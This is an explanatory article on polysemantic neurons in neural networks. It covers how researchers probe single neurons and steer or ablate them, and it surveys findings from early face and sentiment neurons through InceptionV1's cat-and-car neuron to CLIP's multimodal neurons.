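# Neurons that respond to unrelated concepts, and what they show about reading neural networks

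## What a neuron is, and how researchers find out what it responds to

Artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots, consist of many small computing units whose settings are learned in training rather than chosen by a programmer. One unit in an image-recognition network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A unit in a language model responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages.

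In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata calls the cat and car unit the most famous of the units that appear to have several unrelated jobs. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. They could hope to follow the computation unit by unit if each unit stood for one thing, but this looks unlikely to work if many units stand for several unrelated things. Whether a unit really does so depends a good deal on how researchers examine it.

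### One neuron in numbers

A neuron takes in several numbers and puts out one. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of course notes, work through a tiny case with three inputs: 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The neuron has a weight for each input, here 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results:

(0.34 × 0.2) + (−0.02 × 0.4) + (1.01 × 0.6) = 0.666

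Then the neuron applies a nonlinearity, a fixed function whose graph isn't a straight line. Without one, a stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum of the inputs. This example uses ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the output stays at 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. From the same inputs it gets about −3.02, which ReLU turns into zero. The final number is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is far from zero.

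The first neuron's largest weight is on its third input, so that input mostly determines whether the neuron fires. If the inputs were the brightness of three pixels, the weights would be enough to explain what the neuron responds to. Deeper in a network, though, the inputs are the activations of other neurons, and researchers don't know in advance what those mean either, so they need less direct methods.

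In many image networks, a neuron applies the same weights at every position in the picture and produces a map of activations instead of one number. Most researchers still count this as one neuron, though some call it a "channel".

### Neurons inside a language model

Current language models are mostly transformers, a design that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token the model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Every layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step like this, leaving out some rescaling:

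new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The attention part moves information between tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately and contains the neurons. After the last layer, another matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

An MLP neuron computes its activation from the residual stream, much as in the small example above. It also has an output vector, a list of numbers as long as the stream. The neuron multiplies this vector by its activation and adds the result to the stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The activation changes from token to token, but the vector is fixed after training. So even if unrelated inputs activate a neuron, it can only add multiples of the same vector,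 though later layers may use that vector differently in different contexts.

Many recent models, among them Meta's Llama and the open model OLMo, use a slightly more complicated neuron with a gate, in a design called SwiGLU. It takes two weighted sums of the stream, "gate" and "up", and combines them:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

SiLU is close to ReLU. It passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to nearly zero. In between it dips a little below zero, to about −0.28 at the lowest. Some made-up values show what follows:

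| gate | up | SiLU(gate) | activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 |

When the gate value is clearly positive, the activation has the same sign as "up". A ReLU neuron can only add its output vector or do nothing, but a gated neuron can also subtract it, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out. The inputs that make it add may have little to do with those that make it subtract, so some researchers count the two signs separately and call each one a pole of the neuron.

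The bottom rows of the table sometimes matter, even though they look negligible. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, studied a neuron in the last layer of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model whose output vector raises the score of "again". They sorted its activations on about 20 million tokens by the signs of gate and "up". When both were positive, they could not make sense of the strongest cases, one of which fell on "door" and the next on the end of "volcanoes". When gate was positive and "up" negative, which accounted for 67.7% of all activations, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The expected pattern appeared only when both were negative, about 17% of the time. The largest of these activations often fell where "again" was the right next word or a plausible one, for instance on "once". A researcher who collected only the neuron's strongest activations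 would have missed the one function that its output vector suggests.

### Directions, features and the two kinds of neuron

A network doesn't have to give each concept its own neuron. It can also use a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of neurons or of residual-stream entries, treated as a single unit. For example, if a direction has weight 0.6 on one neuron and 0.8 on another, and their activations are 1 and 2, the direction's value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. The Golden Gate Bridge unit is a direction rather than a single neuron.

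A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, either with one neuron or with a direction in its activation space. A monosemantic neuron responds to one concept, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several that seem unrelated. The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition of polysemanticity, which also requires that changing the neuron's activation affect what the model does with each of the concepts. If a neuron fires for both cats and cars, but the rest of the network uses only the car firings, the neuron is polysemantic under the looser definition but not under the stricter one.

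One reason to study single neurons, even if any direction could carry a feature, is that the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately and not on arbitrary mixtures of them. This makes individual neurons more plausible candidates for meaningful units, but it doesn't guarantee that each one has a meaning a person would recognise. In the residual stream, by contrast, no step in the standard design singles out individual entries.

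### Four ways to study a neuron

The simplest and most common procedure is to run the network over a large collection of text or images and look at the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, called its top-activating examples. A language model now often reads these examples and writes a description of what the neuron responds to. The method shows varied, real inputs, but it can't separate things that occur together. If the top sixteen pictures all show dogs on grass, the neuron may respond to the dogs or to the grass. Sixteen examples are also a tiny fraction of millions, and inputs that activate the neuron more weakly may look quite different. The result also depends on the collection. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that different datasets can lead to inconsistent descriptions of the same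 unit.

Feature visualization replaces the search through a collection with an optimisation problem. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) gives it as

x* = arg max a(θ, x)

where x is an image, θ stands for the network's weights, which stay fixed, and a is the neuron's activation. In practice one starts from noise, computes how each pixel would have to change to raise the activation, changes all of them slightly, and repeats. Dumitru Erhan proposed the method in 2009 and held the overall size of the image constant, since otherwise the activation could grow simply because the numbers did. In a network for handwritten digits, as Feucht and Bau recount, early neurons yielded lines and curves in particular places and late ones yielded whole digits.

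An image made this way contains what activates the neuron, without the grass that happened to be under the dogs. *Feature Visualization* (2017) warns that even a genuine example may mislead by showing only one "facet" of what a feature represents. The optimisation settles on one kind of image, and a neuron that responds to two unrelated concepts may have two. The method doesn't carry over directly to text, because it relies on small changes and no word lies halfway between "cat" and "car".

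Both procedures concern the neuron's inputs. To find out whether the neuron affects what the network does, researchers intervene on it. In ablation, they switch it off or fix it at a constant value and see what changes. Feucht and Bau describe a network that classifies scenes and has a unit for snow. Setting that unit to zero reduced accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10 percent. In a network that generates pictures of churches, setting twenty tree units to zero removed more than half of the tree pixels.

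If performance drops when a neuron is set to zero, that is good evidence that the network was using it. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence that the network wasn't using it, because other parts sometimes compensate, which researchers call the hydra effect. But if a neuron is never at zero in normal operation, setting it to zero may cause damage simply because the later layers have never received that value.

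Researchers can also steer a network by forcing a unit to a chosen value, usually a high one, and watching the output. In an image generator of the same kind, turning up "door" units at a spot in the picture made the network draw a door there if a door made sense, but nothing appeared in the sky. The units could therefore cause doors to appear, but their effect depended on what the rest of the network had computed.

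Steering can show that a unit is able to produce an effect, which looking at examples cannot. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention how hard it is to find a steering strength that has an effect without ruining the output. A very high strength may also produce behaviour that the unit never causes on its own. Successful steering doesn't rule out that other parts of the model play the same role. For example, Barez and colleagues point out that even if a direction steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, the model may represent refusal in other places too.

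### What makes a neuron fire, and what it adds

Researchers use top-activating examples and feature visualization to find out what makes a neuron fire, and ablation and steering to study what its firing does. A lot of confusion comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about the other. In a language model, researchers can also take a shortcut to studying a neuron's effects by multiplying its output vector by the matrix that produces the token scores, which shows which tokens' scores go up and which go down.

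The two answers can differ a lot. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and competition but promotes the concept of war. The feature covers expressions like "trade war" and "bidding war", which is hard to see from either fact alone. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports another feature that makes a model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs.

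To see how general this is, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions of several thousand units, both neurons and directions, in four language models. To test how well a description predicted a unit's inputs, they had a language model write new sentences that should make the unit fire and others that should not. To test how well it predicted the unit's effect on outputs, they steered the unit while the model continued openings such as "I think". They did the same with two random units, and a second model picked which of the three sets of texts fitted the description. Descriptions based on top-activating examples generally did better on the input test, while those based on outputs generally did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Combining the two tended to work best overall. A label based only on what makes a neuron fire is therefore often a poor guide to its effect.

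Someone who judges a neuron by its top-activating examples can even get the direction of its effect wrong. Gerstner and Schütze compared what neurons in twelve models respond to with what those neurons add. In the early and middle layers, neurons tend to add more of what they respond to, while those in later layers lean towards removing it. A neuron that removes what it responds to might fire when "review" is a likely next word and then make that word less likely. Someone who had seen only its top-activating examples would call it a "review" neuron and probably expect it to make the word more likely.

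### When two things count as unrelated

Whether the concepts a polysemantic neuron responds to seem unrelated depends on what the observer knows. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show a neuron in a Llama model that is active in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics have nothing in common, but in both cases the neuron raises the score of the token "John" by firing negatively, which subtracts its output vector. An automated description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

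Cammarata describes a neuron whose responses are linked by its training history. It first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Without the middle step, the pairing of "iy" and "do it yourself" looks arbitrary. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that whether a neuron is monosemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept.

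A person with enough imagination can also find a link between almost any two things, so a claim that a neuron has one function or several needs a test that doesn't depend on the reader's sense of what belongs together. One test is to check whether the neuron serves the same function in the different contexts that activate it. Another is to write down a description of what the neuron responds to, then see whether that description predicts its activation on new inputs.

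In the input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, a description passes if sentences written to fit it produce a higher average activation than neutral sentences. The description "cat faces" would pass an equivalent test on the cat and car neuron, even though it leaves out cars. To detect the response to cars, researchers have to start from the inputs that activate the neuron and check how many of them the description covers.

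## Single-concept detectors and the first mixed neurons, 2012 to 2020

The idea that one neuron might stand for one concept came to machine learning partly from neuroscience. Neuroscientists had recorded brain cells that seemed to respond only to faces or hands, and perhaps even to particular people. They called the extreme case a "grandmother neuron". In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked whether an artificial network could develop such a unit from unlabeled pictures.

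"Building High-Level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning" (2012) describes a nine-layer network with a billion connections, trained for three days on 1,000 machines. The training data consisted of one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Without using any labels for faces, the training procedure adjusted each layer so that few of its units were active at once but their activations still contained enough information to reconstruct the layer's input.

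Afterwards they tested every neuron as a face detector on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 showed faces. For each neuron they tried 20 cut-off values and kept the one that best separated faces from everything else. The best neuron was right 81.7% of the time. Answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple templates cut from the training images scored 74%. Other neurons reached about 75% for cat faces and 77% for human bodies. When the team retrained the network without the images in which face-detection software had found a face, the best face neuron scored 72.5%, slightly below the best template. The original neuron's accuracy therefore depended on the faces in the training data and not just on the design of the network.

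This was a striking result for a 2012 conference paper, though the neuron still got almost one image in five wrong. The test also did little to show what else the neuron responded to. The images without faces were random pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Few of them showed teapots, so a face neuron that also fired for teapots would have scored almost as well.

### Scoring units against labelled concepts

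Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested each unit against more than a thousand concepts instead of one. They assembled images with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them accurate to the pixel. For each unit, they chose a cut-off that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of positions in the whole collection, enlarged its map of activations to the size of the picture, and marked the region above the cut-off. Then they compared this region with the one labelled, say, "lamp":

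score = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one of them

Both counts run over all the relevant images. If the unit's region covers 100 pixels, the lamps cover 200, and 60 pixels are in both, the score is 60 / (100 + 200 − 60) = 0.25. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass if about 8% of each overlaps the other. They report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

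Raters also checked the automatic labels for AlexNet, an early image classifier. In its last convolutional layer, they agreed with an earlier human description for 194 of 256 units. Among those units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, while a second group accepted 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, partly because the collection had few concepts that suited such simple units. Some disagreements were about the level of description, as when a person wrote "horizontal lines" for a unit and the procedure chose "crosswalk".

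The most important experiment tested whether individual units are easier to interpret than random combinations of them. A 2013 paper had found no difference. If that were generally true, there would be little reason to study individual units rather than any other direction. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures, using a rotation that the next layer could exactly undo. The network could still classify as well as before, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Concepts in that layer therefore line up with individual units far more often than with random directions.

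This is good evidence for looking at neurons, but it doesn't show that each neuron responds to only one concept. If a unit passed the threshold for several concepts, Bau and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring label. Their illustrations include a unit that responds to horses and dogs and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. They called these generalisations of a concept. That seems fair for horses and dogs, and the jets may also have been white and roughly ellipsoid.

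### A single unit for sentiment

A text model provided an even clearer example. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, which in English is usually the next character. The network, an older type than the transformer, read the text in order and updated a summary of 4,096 numbers, one per unit, after each byte. The training task didn't include the star ratings.

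The team then fitted a simple classifier that used these 4,096 numbers to classify reviews as positive or negative, and noticed that one unit contributed far more than the others. A single cut-off on this unit classified 92.30% of film reviews from the site IMDB correctly, compared with 92.88% for the classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that almost everything the model retained about sentiment was in one number. The comparison shows that the other units had little to add, but they could still have contained information about sentiment, because copies of the same information wouldn't have raised the accuracy.

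They also forced the unit to a fixed value while the model wrote reviews. With the unit set to 1, the model produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it wrote a complaint about a blank package with no barcode. The negative reviews sometimes included praise, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. So the unit both tracked sentiment in text the model read and influenced sentiment in text it wrote, which is more than the test on the face neuron could establish.

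The reason a whole concept ended up in one unit remained unclear. Radford and colleagues suggested that knowing a review's sentiment helps a lot in predicting its next words. They also suggested that because the network's gates act on each unit separately, they might favour storing a concept in one unit over spreading it across many.

### Removing the selective units

If units like these did most of the important work, removing them should hurt a network more than removing others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on three image classifiers. They measured how strongly each unit favoured one class of image with

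selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

where m is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and r is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else gets (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A unit that fires only for cats gets 1, and one that treats all classes alike gets 0.

They removed units one at a time by setting them to zero and recorded how much the network's error on test images increased. Setting units to their average value instead did more damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity and damage had a rank correlation of 0.095, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In an eleven-layer network for small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing less selective units tended to do more damage. Most of that correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. Removing selective units from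 a fifty-layer network trained on ImageNet also did no extra damage.

Results on batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, also suggest that a network doesn't need single-concept units to perform well. Morcos and colleagues found that the technique makes units less selective for classes. Bau and colleagues found that it considerably reduces the number of concept detectors, though in their comparison the network trained with it was slightly more accurate than the one without. Morcos and colleagues also warned that studying highly selective units, or the images that best activate them, may be misleading.

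Their experiment is limited as a test of concept detectors because it measured selectivity for classes and not for features, as they acknowledge. A fur detector would respond to dozens of animal classes, so it would get a low selectivity score. If removing it did a lot of harm, as it might, it would count as evidence against selective units. One study suggests that units selective for a feature can matter in this way. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Ukita (2018) found that removing units with a strong preference for lines at one angle damaged accuracy more than removing units with a weak preference.

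The other weakness is that an average over all test images hides damage to a single class. If a unit matters only for ski resorts, one of a thousand classes, even a large loss of accuracy on ski resorts barely changes the average. Removing the snow unit that Feucht and Bau describe lowered accuracy on that one class, which would have been hard to see in an overall average.

Redundancy complicates the result further, because if three units detect dogs, removing any one of them may do little. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a follow-up that confirmed the finding for units removed one at a time. When several were removed together, however, selectivity appeared mildly beneficial. The original finding now supports only the claim that a unit's preference for one class is a poor guide to how much the network depends on that unit.

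### Several appearances or several concepts

Other researchers were finding neurons that a single label didn't describe well. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) began with the output neuron for "grocery store" in a version of AlexNet. This neuron has to respond to shelves of fruit, to a cashier and to a shopfront seen from the car park. Optimising one image to activate it tended to produce an incoherent mixture of these.

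To separate them, Nguyen and colleagues recorded a late layer's activations on each of the roughly 1,300 training images of a class. They sorted the images into ten groups with similar activations, averaged the 15 most typical images of each group, and started the optimisation from this blurry average. Different starting points led to different pictures, which they called facets. For the bell pepper neuron they got a single red pepper, several yellow ones, and green ones still on the plant.

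The grocery store neuron is still not polysemantic. Its training labels put all those scenes into one class, so its facets are different appearances of one concept. Hidden neurons have no such labels, so for each one Nguyen and colleagues used the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activated it most. Neurons in the first two layers had no noticeable facets, and from the third layer on the facets grew more varied. One sixth-layer neuron's optimised image looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver, and the images that activated it most also included whales and sharks.

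They suggested it might be a "something underwater" neuron. It might also be a real mixture of separate concepts that later layers use for many different classes. Or the sorting into groups might have been too coarse to separate the turtles from the divers. They tried two other methods for tracing which parts of an image activated such neurons, but neither showed which explanation was correct.

### The cat and car neuron

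Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave a more confident answer in *Zoom In*, an essay that mostly defends the study of single neurons. They had spent thousands of hours examining neurons, mainly in an image classifier called InceptionV1, and believed that the typical neuron, or sometimes a direction, can be understood. Because many other researchers doubted this, they set out the evidence for one family of neurons in detail.

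These neurons respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Images optimised to activate them show curves, and so do the photographs that activate them most strongly. Photographs that activate them moderately show imperfect or slightly rotated curves. The neurons also respond as expected to artificial drawings of curves. When a picture is rotated, one neuron gradually stops firing while the next in the family starts.

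The remaining evidence comes from the network's weights. The connections into a curve neuron pick out shorter curve segments arranged along the right arc, and later neurons use its output to detect circles and spirals. The team also set all the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of the real one, and it behaved much like the original. A companion article, *Curve Detectors*, concludes that any second function of these neurons would have to be rare.

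Olah and colleagues also describe a neuron that responds to dog heads facing either left or right. Over three layers, the network processes the two directions in separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines them. Like the bell pepper neuron, this neuron responds to two facets of one concept, and its inputs show how it comes to respond to both.

Neuron 55 in a layer named 4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues concluded from feature visualization that no hidden feature links them. The optimised images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and "not some subtle shared feature". If the neuron responded only to pairs of bright round spots, such as eyes and headlights, adding whiskers to the images would not have increased its response. The legs are even harder to explain this way, since they have no paired spots.

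This argument is reasonable, but it has much less evidence behind it than the case for the curve neurons, because Olah and colleagues don't report the full set of tests for neuron 55. A neuron this deep in the network also receives much of its input from units that may already respond to whole cat faces. Whiskers could appear in the optimised image because those earlier units respond to them, even if neuron 55 contributes something more general to later layers. The argument is about what activates the neuron and doesn't establish how the rest of the network uses its output.

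Such neurons were a serious obstacle to understanding a network one neuron at a time. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight covers 25 possible relations between those meanings. A weight from a neuron that responds to both cats and cars might be positive because of the cats, the cars or both.

### From a car detector to dog neurons

Olah and colleagues found a circuit suggesting that neurons can become mixed even when the network has learned to separate the concepts. In layer 4c of InceptionV1, two layers before neuron 55, one neuron detects cars and apparently nothing else. The weights into it favour windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

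The next layer has no equally clean car neuron. Instead, the car detector connects strongly to several neurons that seem to respond mainly to dogs. The network had separated cars from other things and then mixed them with dogs, which is why Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons "in some sense, deliberate". They named the phenomenon superposition and proposed that it saves neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, so later layers can usually tell them apart by the combination of neurons that fire.

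The weights show that the car signal reaches the dog neurons, but they don't by themselves show that later layers recover it from there and use it to recognise cars. This one circuit is enough to establish that mixing isn't always a failure to tell things apart, but not how many mixed neurons arise this way.

Mixing also occurs among much simpler features. The layer that contains the curve detectors has a "double curve" neuron, which responds to curves at two very different orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on this layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions. The three directions that contributed most to the neuron were two ordinary curve detectors, one for each orientation, and one that responded to both. When Gorton made the autoencoder use fewer directions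 at a time, the direction that responded to both weakened and the two ordinary curve detectors grew stronger. This fits the view that the neuron combines two separate features, although the setting that separates them most cleanly may not be the one that best describes the network.

### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) looked for mixed neurons among the 2,048 neurons in the layer just before the output of ResNet-50, a later image classifier. Neuron 1929, for instance, responds to both lipstick and wild boars.

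Their way of splitting such a neuron relies on the layer below it. Two images may activate a neuron equally strongly through quite different inputs. For each of the 100 images that activate the neuron most, they calculated how much every neuron in the previous layer contributed:

contribution = activation of the earlier neuron × effect of a small change in it on the later neuron

Suppose, with made-up numbers and labels, that neuron 1929 had only four inputs:

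| Image | Red gloss | Tube shape | Bristles | Snout | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Boar | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The activation is 8 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them, but the lists of contributions have nothing in common. Dreyer and colleagues sorted the 100 lists into two groups with a standard clustering method and treated each group as a "virtual neuron". To classify a new image, they computed its list and assigned the image to the nearer group.

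Images can also be grouped by the activations of all the neurons in the same layer, but those activations reflect everything in the picture. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, an aeroplane or a boat elsewhere in the scene makes the layer's activations differ between two images, even though it is irrelevant to that neuron. Tracing the neuron's own inputs largely avoids this problem.

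To compare the two approaches, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that activated the neuron and used CLIP, a large image model, to measure how similar the crops were. Groups made from the traced inputs were more distinct than groups made from the layer's activations, and almost as distinct as groups made by using a different image model to compare the crops directly.

The clustering method can divide any neuron's images into two groups, so a split suggests a mixed neuron only if the groups differ clearly. As measured with CLIP, splitting made a marked difference for "a few hundred" of the 2,048 neurons, and most of the rest seemed to have one concept. In a random sample of five neurons, three looked mixed, but five is too few to estimate a proportion. These results cover only the 100 images that activated each neuron most strongly.

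Even for the clearest examples, the number of concepts a neuron responds to depends on who describes them. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) say that neuron 1506 responds to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks, which sound unrelated. Dreyer and colleagues described its two groups as white spots on dark circular objects and white spots on bird wings, and considered them fairly closely related. On their description, the clocks, locks and birds share a visible property, though it is harder to think of one that lipstick and boars share.

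Neuron 271 is the hardest case for counting mixed neurons by looking at pictures. The images that activate it most strongly show dog ears and toy windmills. CLIP sorted these into separate groups, but the traced inputs did not separate them this way. Dreyer and colleagues think the neuron responds to a triangular shape that both have, and they concluded that CLIP was unreliable here because it grouped the images by object.

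## Neurons in CLIP that recognise a person or place in photographs, drawings and words, 2021

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron in CLIP that responds to a spider, a man in a Spider-Man costume and the printed word "spider". These are all connected to Spider-Man but don't share a shape, as dog ears and toy windmills do. The paper describes many similar neurons and calls them multimodal because each responds to its subject in photographs, drawings and written words.

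### Why matching captions could join a picture and a name

The AI company OpenAI trained CLIP on images and captions from the internet. One side of the model turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length. CLIP scores a pair by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, after scaling both lists to a standard length. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced the model, shows these products for every combination of image and caption in a batch. For each image, the scores become probabilities:

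probability of a caption = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all captions in the batch

Suppose that a photograph of Spider-Man scores 4 with its own caption and 1 and 0 with two others. The probabilities are then about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Training adjusts both sides of the model to raise the first probability. It also raises the probability of the correct image for each caption.

A photograph of Spider-Man, a page from a comic and a poster with the name on it tend to have captions about Spider-Man. Training pushes the vision side to give all three images similar lists of numbers, because they have to score well with similar captions. Recognising written words also helps match images to captions. Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* that captions often repeat the words visible in an image instead of describing what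 it shows.

None of this requires a single neuron for Spider-Man, because the score depends on the final list, and a direction spread over many neurons could contribute to it just as well. Training on a task other than matching pairs also produces these features. Goh and colleagues looked at an earlier version of CLIP that learned to predict text piece by piece, as a language model does, and its features seemed pretty similar.

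### What the neurons respond to

The team studied CLIP's vision side, so a neuron that responds to a word is responding to a picture of that word, not to a caption. They focused on the roughly 2,500 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a mid-sized model. For each neuron, they looked at the images and the pictures of English words that activated it most, and at images optimised to activate it.

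Ordinary feature visualization tends to mix a neuron's facets together, so Goh and colleagues added a term that pulls the optimisation towards a theme, such as faces, logos or text, which they defined with a set of example images. The resulting picture shows, for instance, what kind of face activates the neuron. But because the researcher picks the theme, the picture doesn't show how much the neuron responds to faces in ordinary use.

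The Spider-Man neuron, number 244, responds to the hero in costume, to comics and drawings, to real spiders and to the word "spider". It also responds to other heroes and villains from the films. The team compared it with a person detector in InceptionV1, which responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

They also classified a sample of 50 neurons from this layer. They judged 76% to be interpretable and 18% to be polysemantic with facets that made sense, and could not make sense of the remaining 6%. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 88%. They relied mainly on each neuron's strongest responses.

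The neuron the researchers tested most thoroughly responds to Donald Trump, the only person for whom they found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. They collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees, and someone who couldn't see the activations sorted the images into categories. Over 90% of the images with an activation more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. These images included caricatures, effigies and campaign hats as well as photographs. People who had worked closely with Trump, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, activated the neuron more weakly.

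A high activation is therefore a reliable sign of Trump. The test doesn't show that every picture of Trump produces a high activation, because the team chose the images by their activation. To check this, they searched the web for photographs of various public figures giving a speech. The photographs of Trump had by far the highest typical activation.

Images of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags gave clearly negative values, which surprised the team. They checked with twenty new pictures from searches for "black rights" and "gay rights", and found values of roughly −3 to −6 standard deviations. The negative values seem to represent a political opposite, but they probably have little effect on what CLIP does, because they are measured before the ReLU step, which turns them all into zero.

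Most of the people CLIP can recognise have no neuron of their own. The team found none for Jennifer Aniston, for example, but a neuron for the television series "Friends" responds to her.

#### Emotions

Dozens of neurons respond to emotions. One responds to smiles and to words like "joy". Another responds to "OMG!" and to surprised faces, even when they are mostly hidden. English has many more words for emotions than the layer has emotion neurons, so Goh and colleagues calculated which neurons most increase an image's match with sentences such as "I am feeling jealous". They found a "success" neuron and a "grumpy" neuron for "jealous", and a "relaxed" neuron and the same "grumpy" neuron for "bored".

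Because the calculation involved approximations, the team also tested it by feeding the model a blank image and turning up the most important neuron for each emotion. This improved the image's match with the emotion word, which is good evidence that these neurons affect the output. The sums are less certain, because the team removed some neurons from them by hand.

#### Places

Region neurons respond to the names of countries and cities, and to local buildings, clothing, wildlife and well-known people. Many also respond to their region on an unlabelled world map. They range from a neuron for the northern hemisphere, which also responds to moose and coniferous forest, to one for the West Coast of the United States. By a conservative count, about 4% of the neurons in the layer are regional, and a looser definition might double that.

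One of the model's three Africa neurons responds more strongly to "Ghana" than to any other word. The team labelled more than 400 images for this neuron, again without seeing the activations. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and similar national symbols. Medium-strength activations, which are much more common, came mostly from images of people of African descent. The strongest examples alone would suggest that the neuron detects national symbols.

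Not every place has its own neuron. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, CLIP could often identify San Francisco as the location of a personal photograph, and sometimes the neighbourhood too. But the researchers found no San Francisco neuron, and no simple combination of neurons such as "California" plus "city". They suspected that the information lay in a direction, like the Golden Gate Bridge unit in a language model, or in some more complicated structure.

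Although OpenAI had filtered CLIP's training data to be in English, a "positivity" neuron responds to "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias" as well as to "Thank You". Chinese or Arabic writing activates the neuron for the matching region, but the team found no case in which CLIP recognised what the words meant.

### The comparison with human neurons

Goh and colleagues say these neurons are similar to ones that Quiroga and colleagues reported in 2005, which were recorded in epilepsy patients with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain important for memory. One neuron fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, pictures of her as Catwoman, drawings of her and her written name. According to Feucht and Bau, it didn't fire for other famous actors.

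The CLIP neurons look less selective than the human neuron. The Spider-Man neuron also fires for ordinary spiders, and a Barack Obama neuron also fires for Michelle Obama. Goh and colleagues accept that this distinguishes them from "grandmother neurons" as many neuroscientists understand the term, and prefer to think of them as topic detectors. Some of the difference may come from the tests, because a patient can look at only a limited number of pictures, while the CLIP team could search millions of images for anything that activated a neuron. A search that large might reveal more associations in the human neuron too.

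Another weakness of the comparison is that similar responses don't mean the two kinds of neuron have a similar purpose. In the interview that the CLIP paper quotes, Quiroga spoke of turning visual shapes into "conceptual memory-related information", but CLIP's vision side processes each image separately and keeps no memory of it afterwards. Goh and colleagues left the part about memory out of their main text, with a note that it was less relevant to them.

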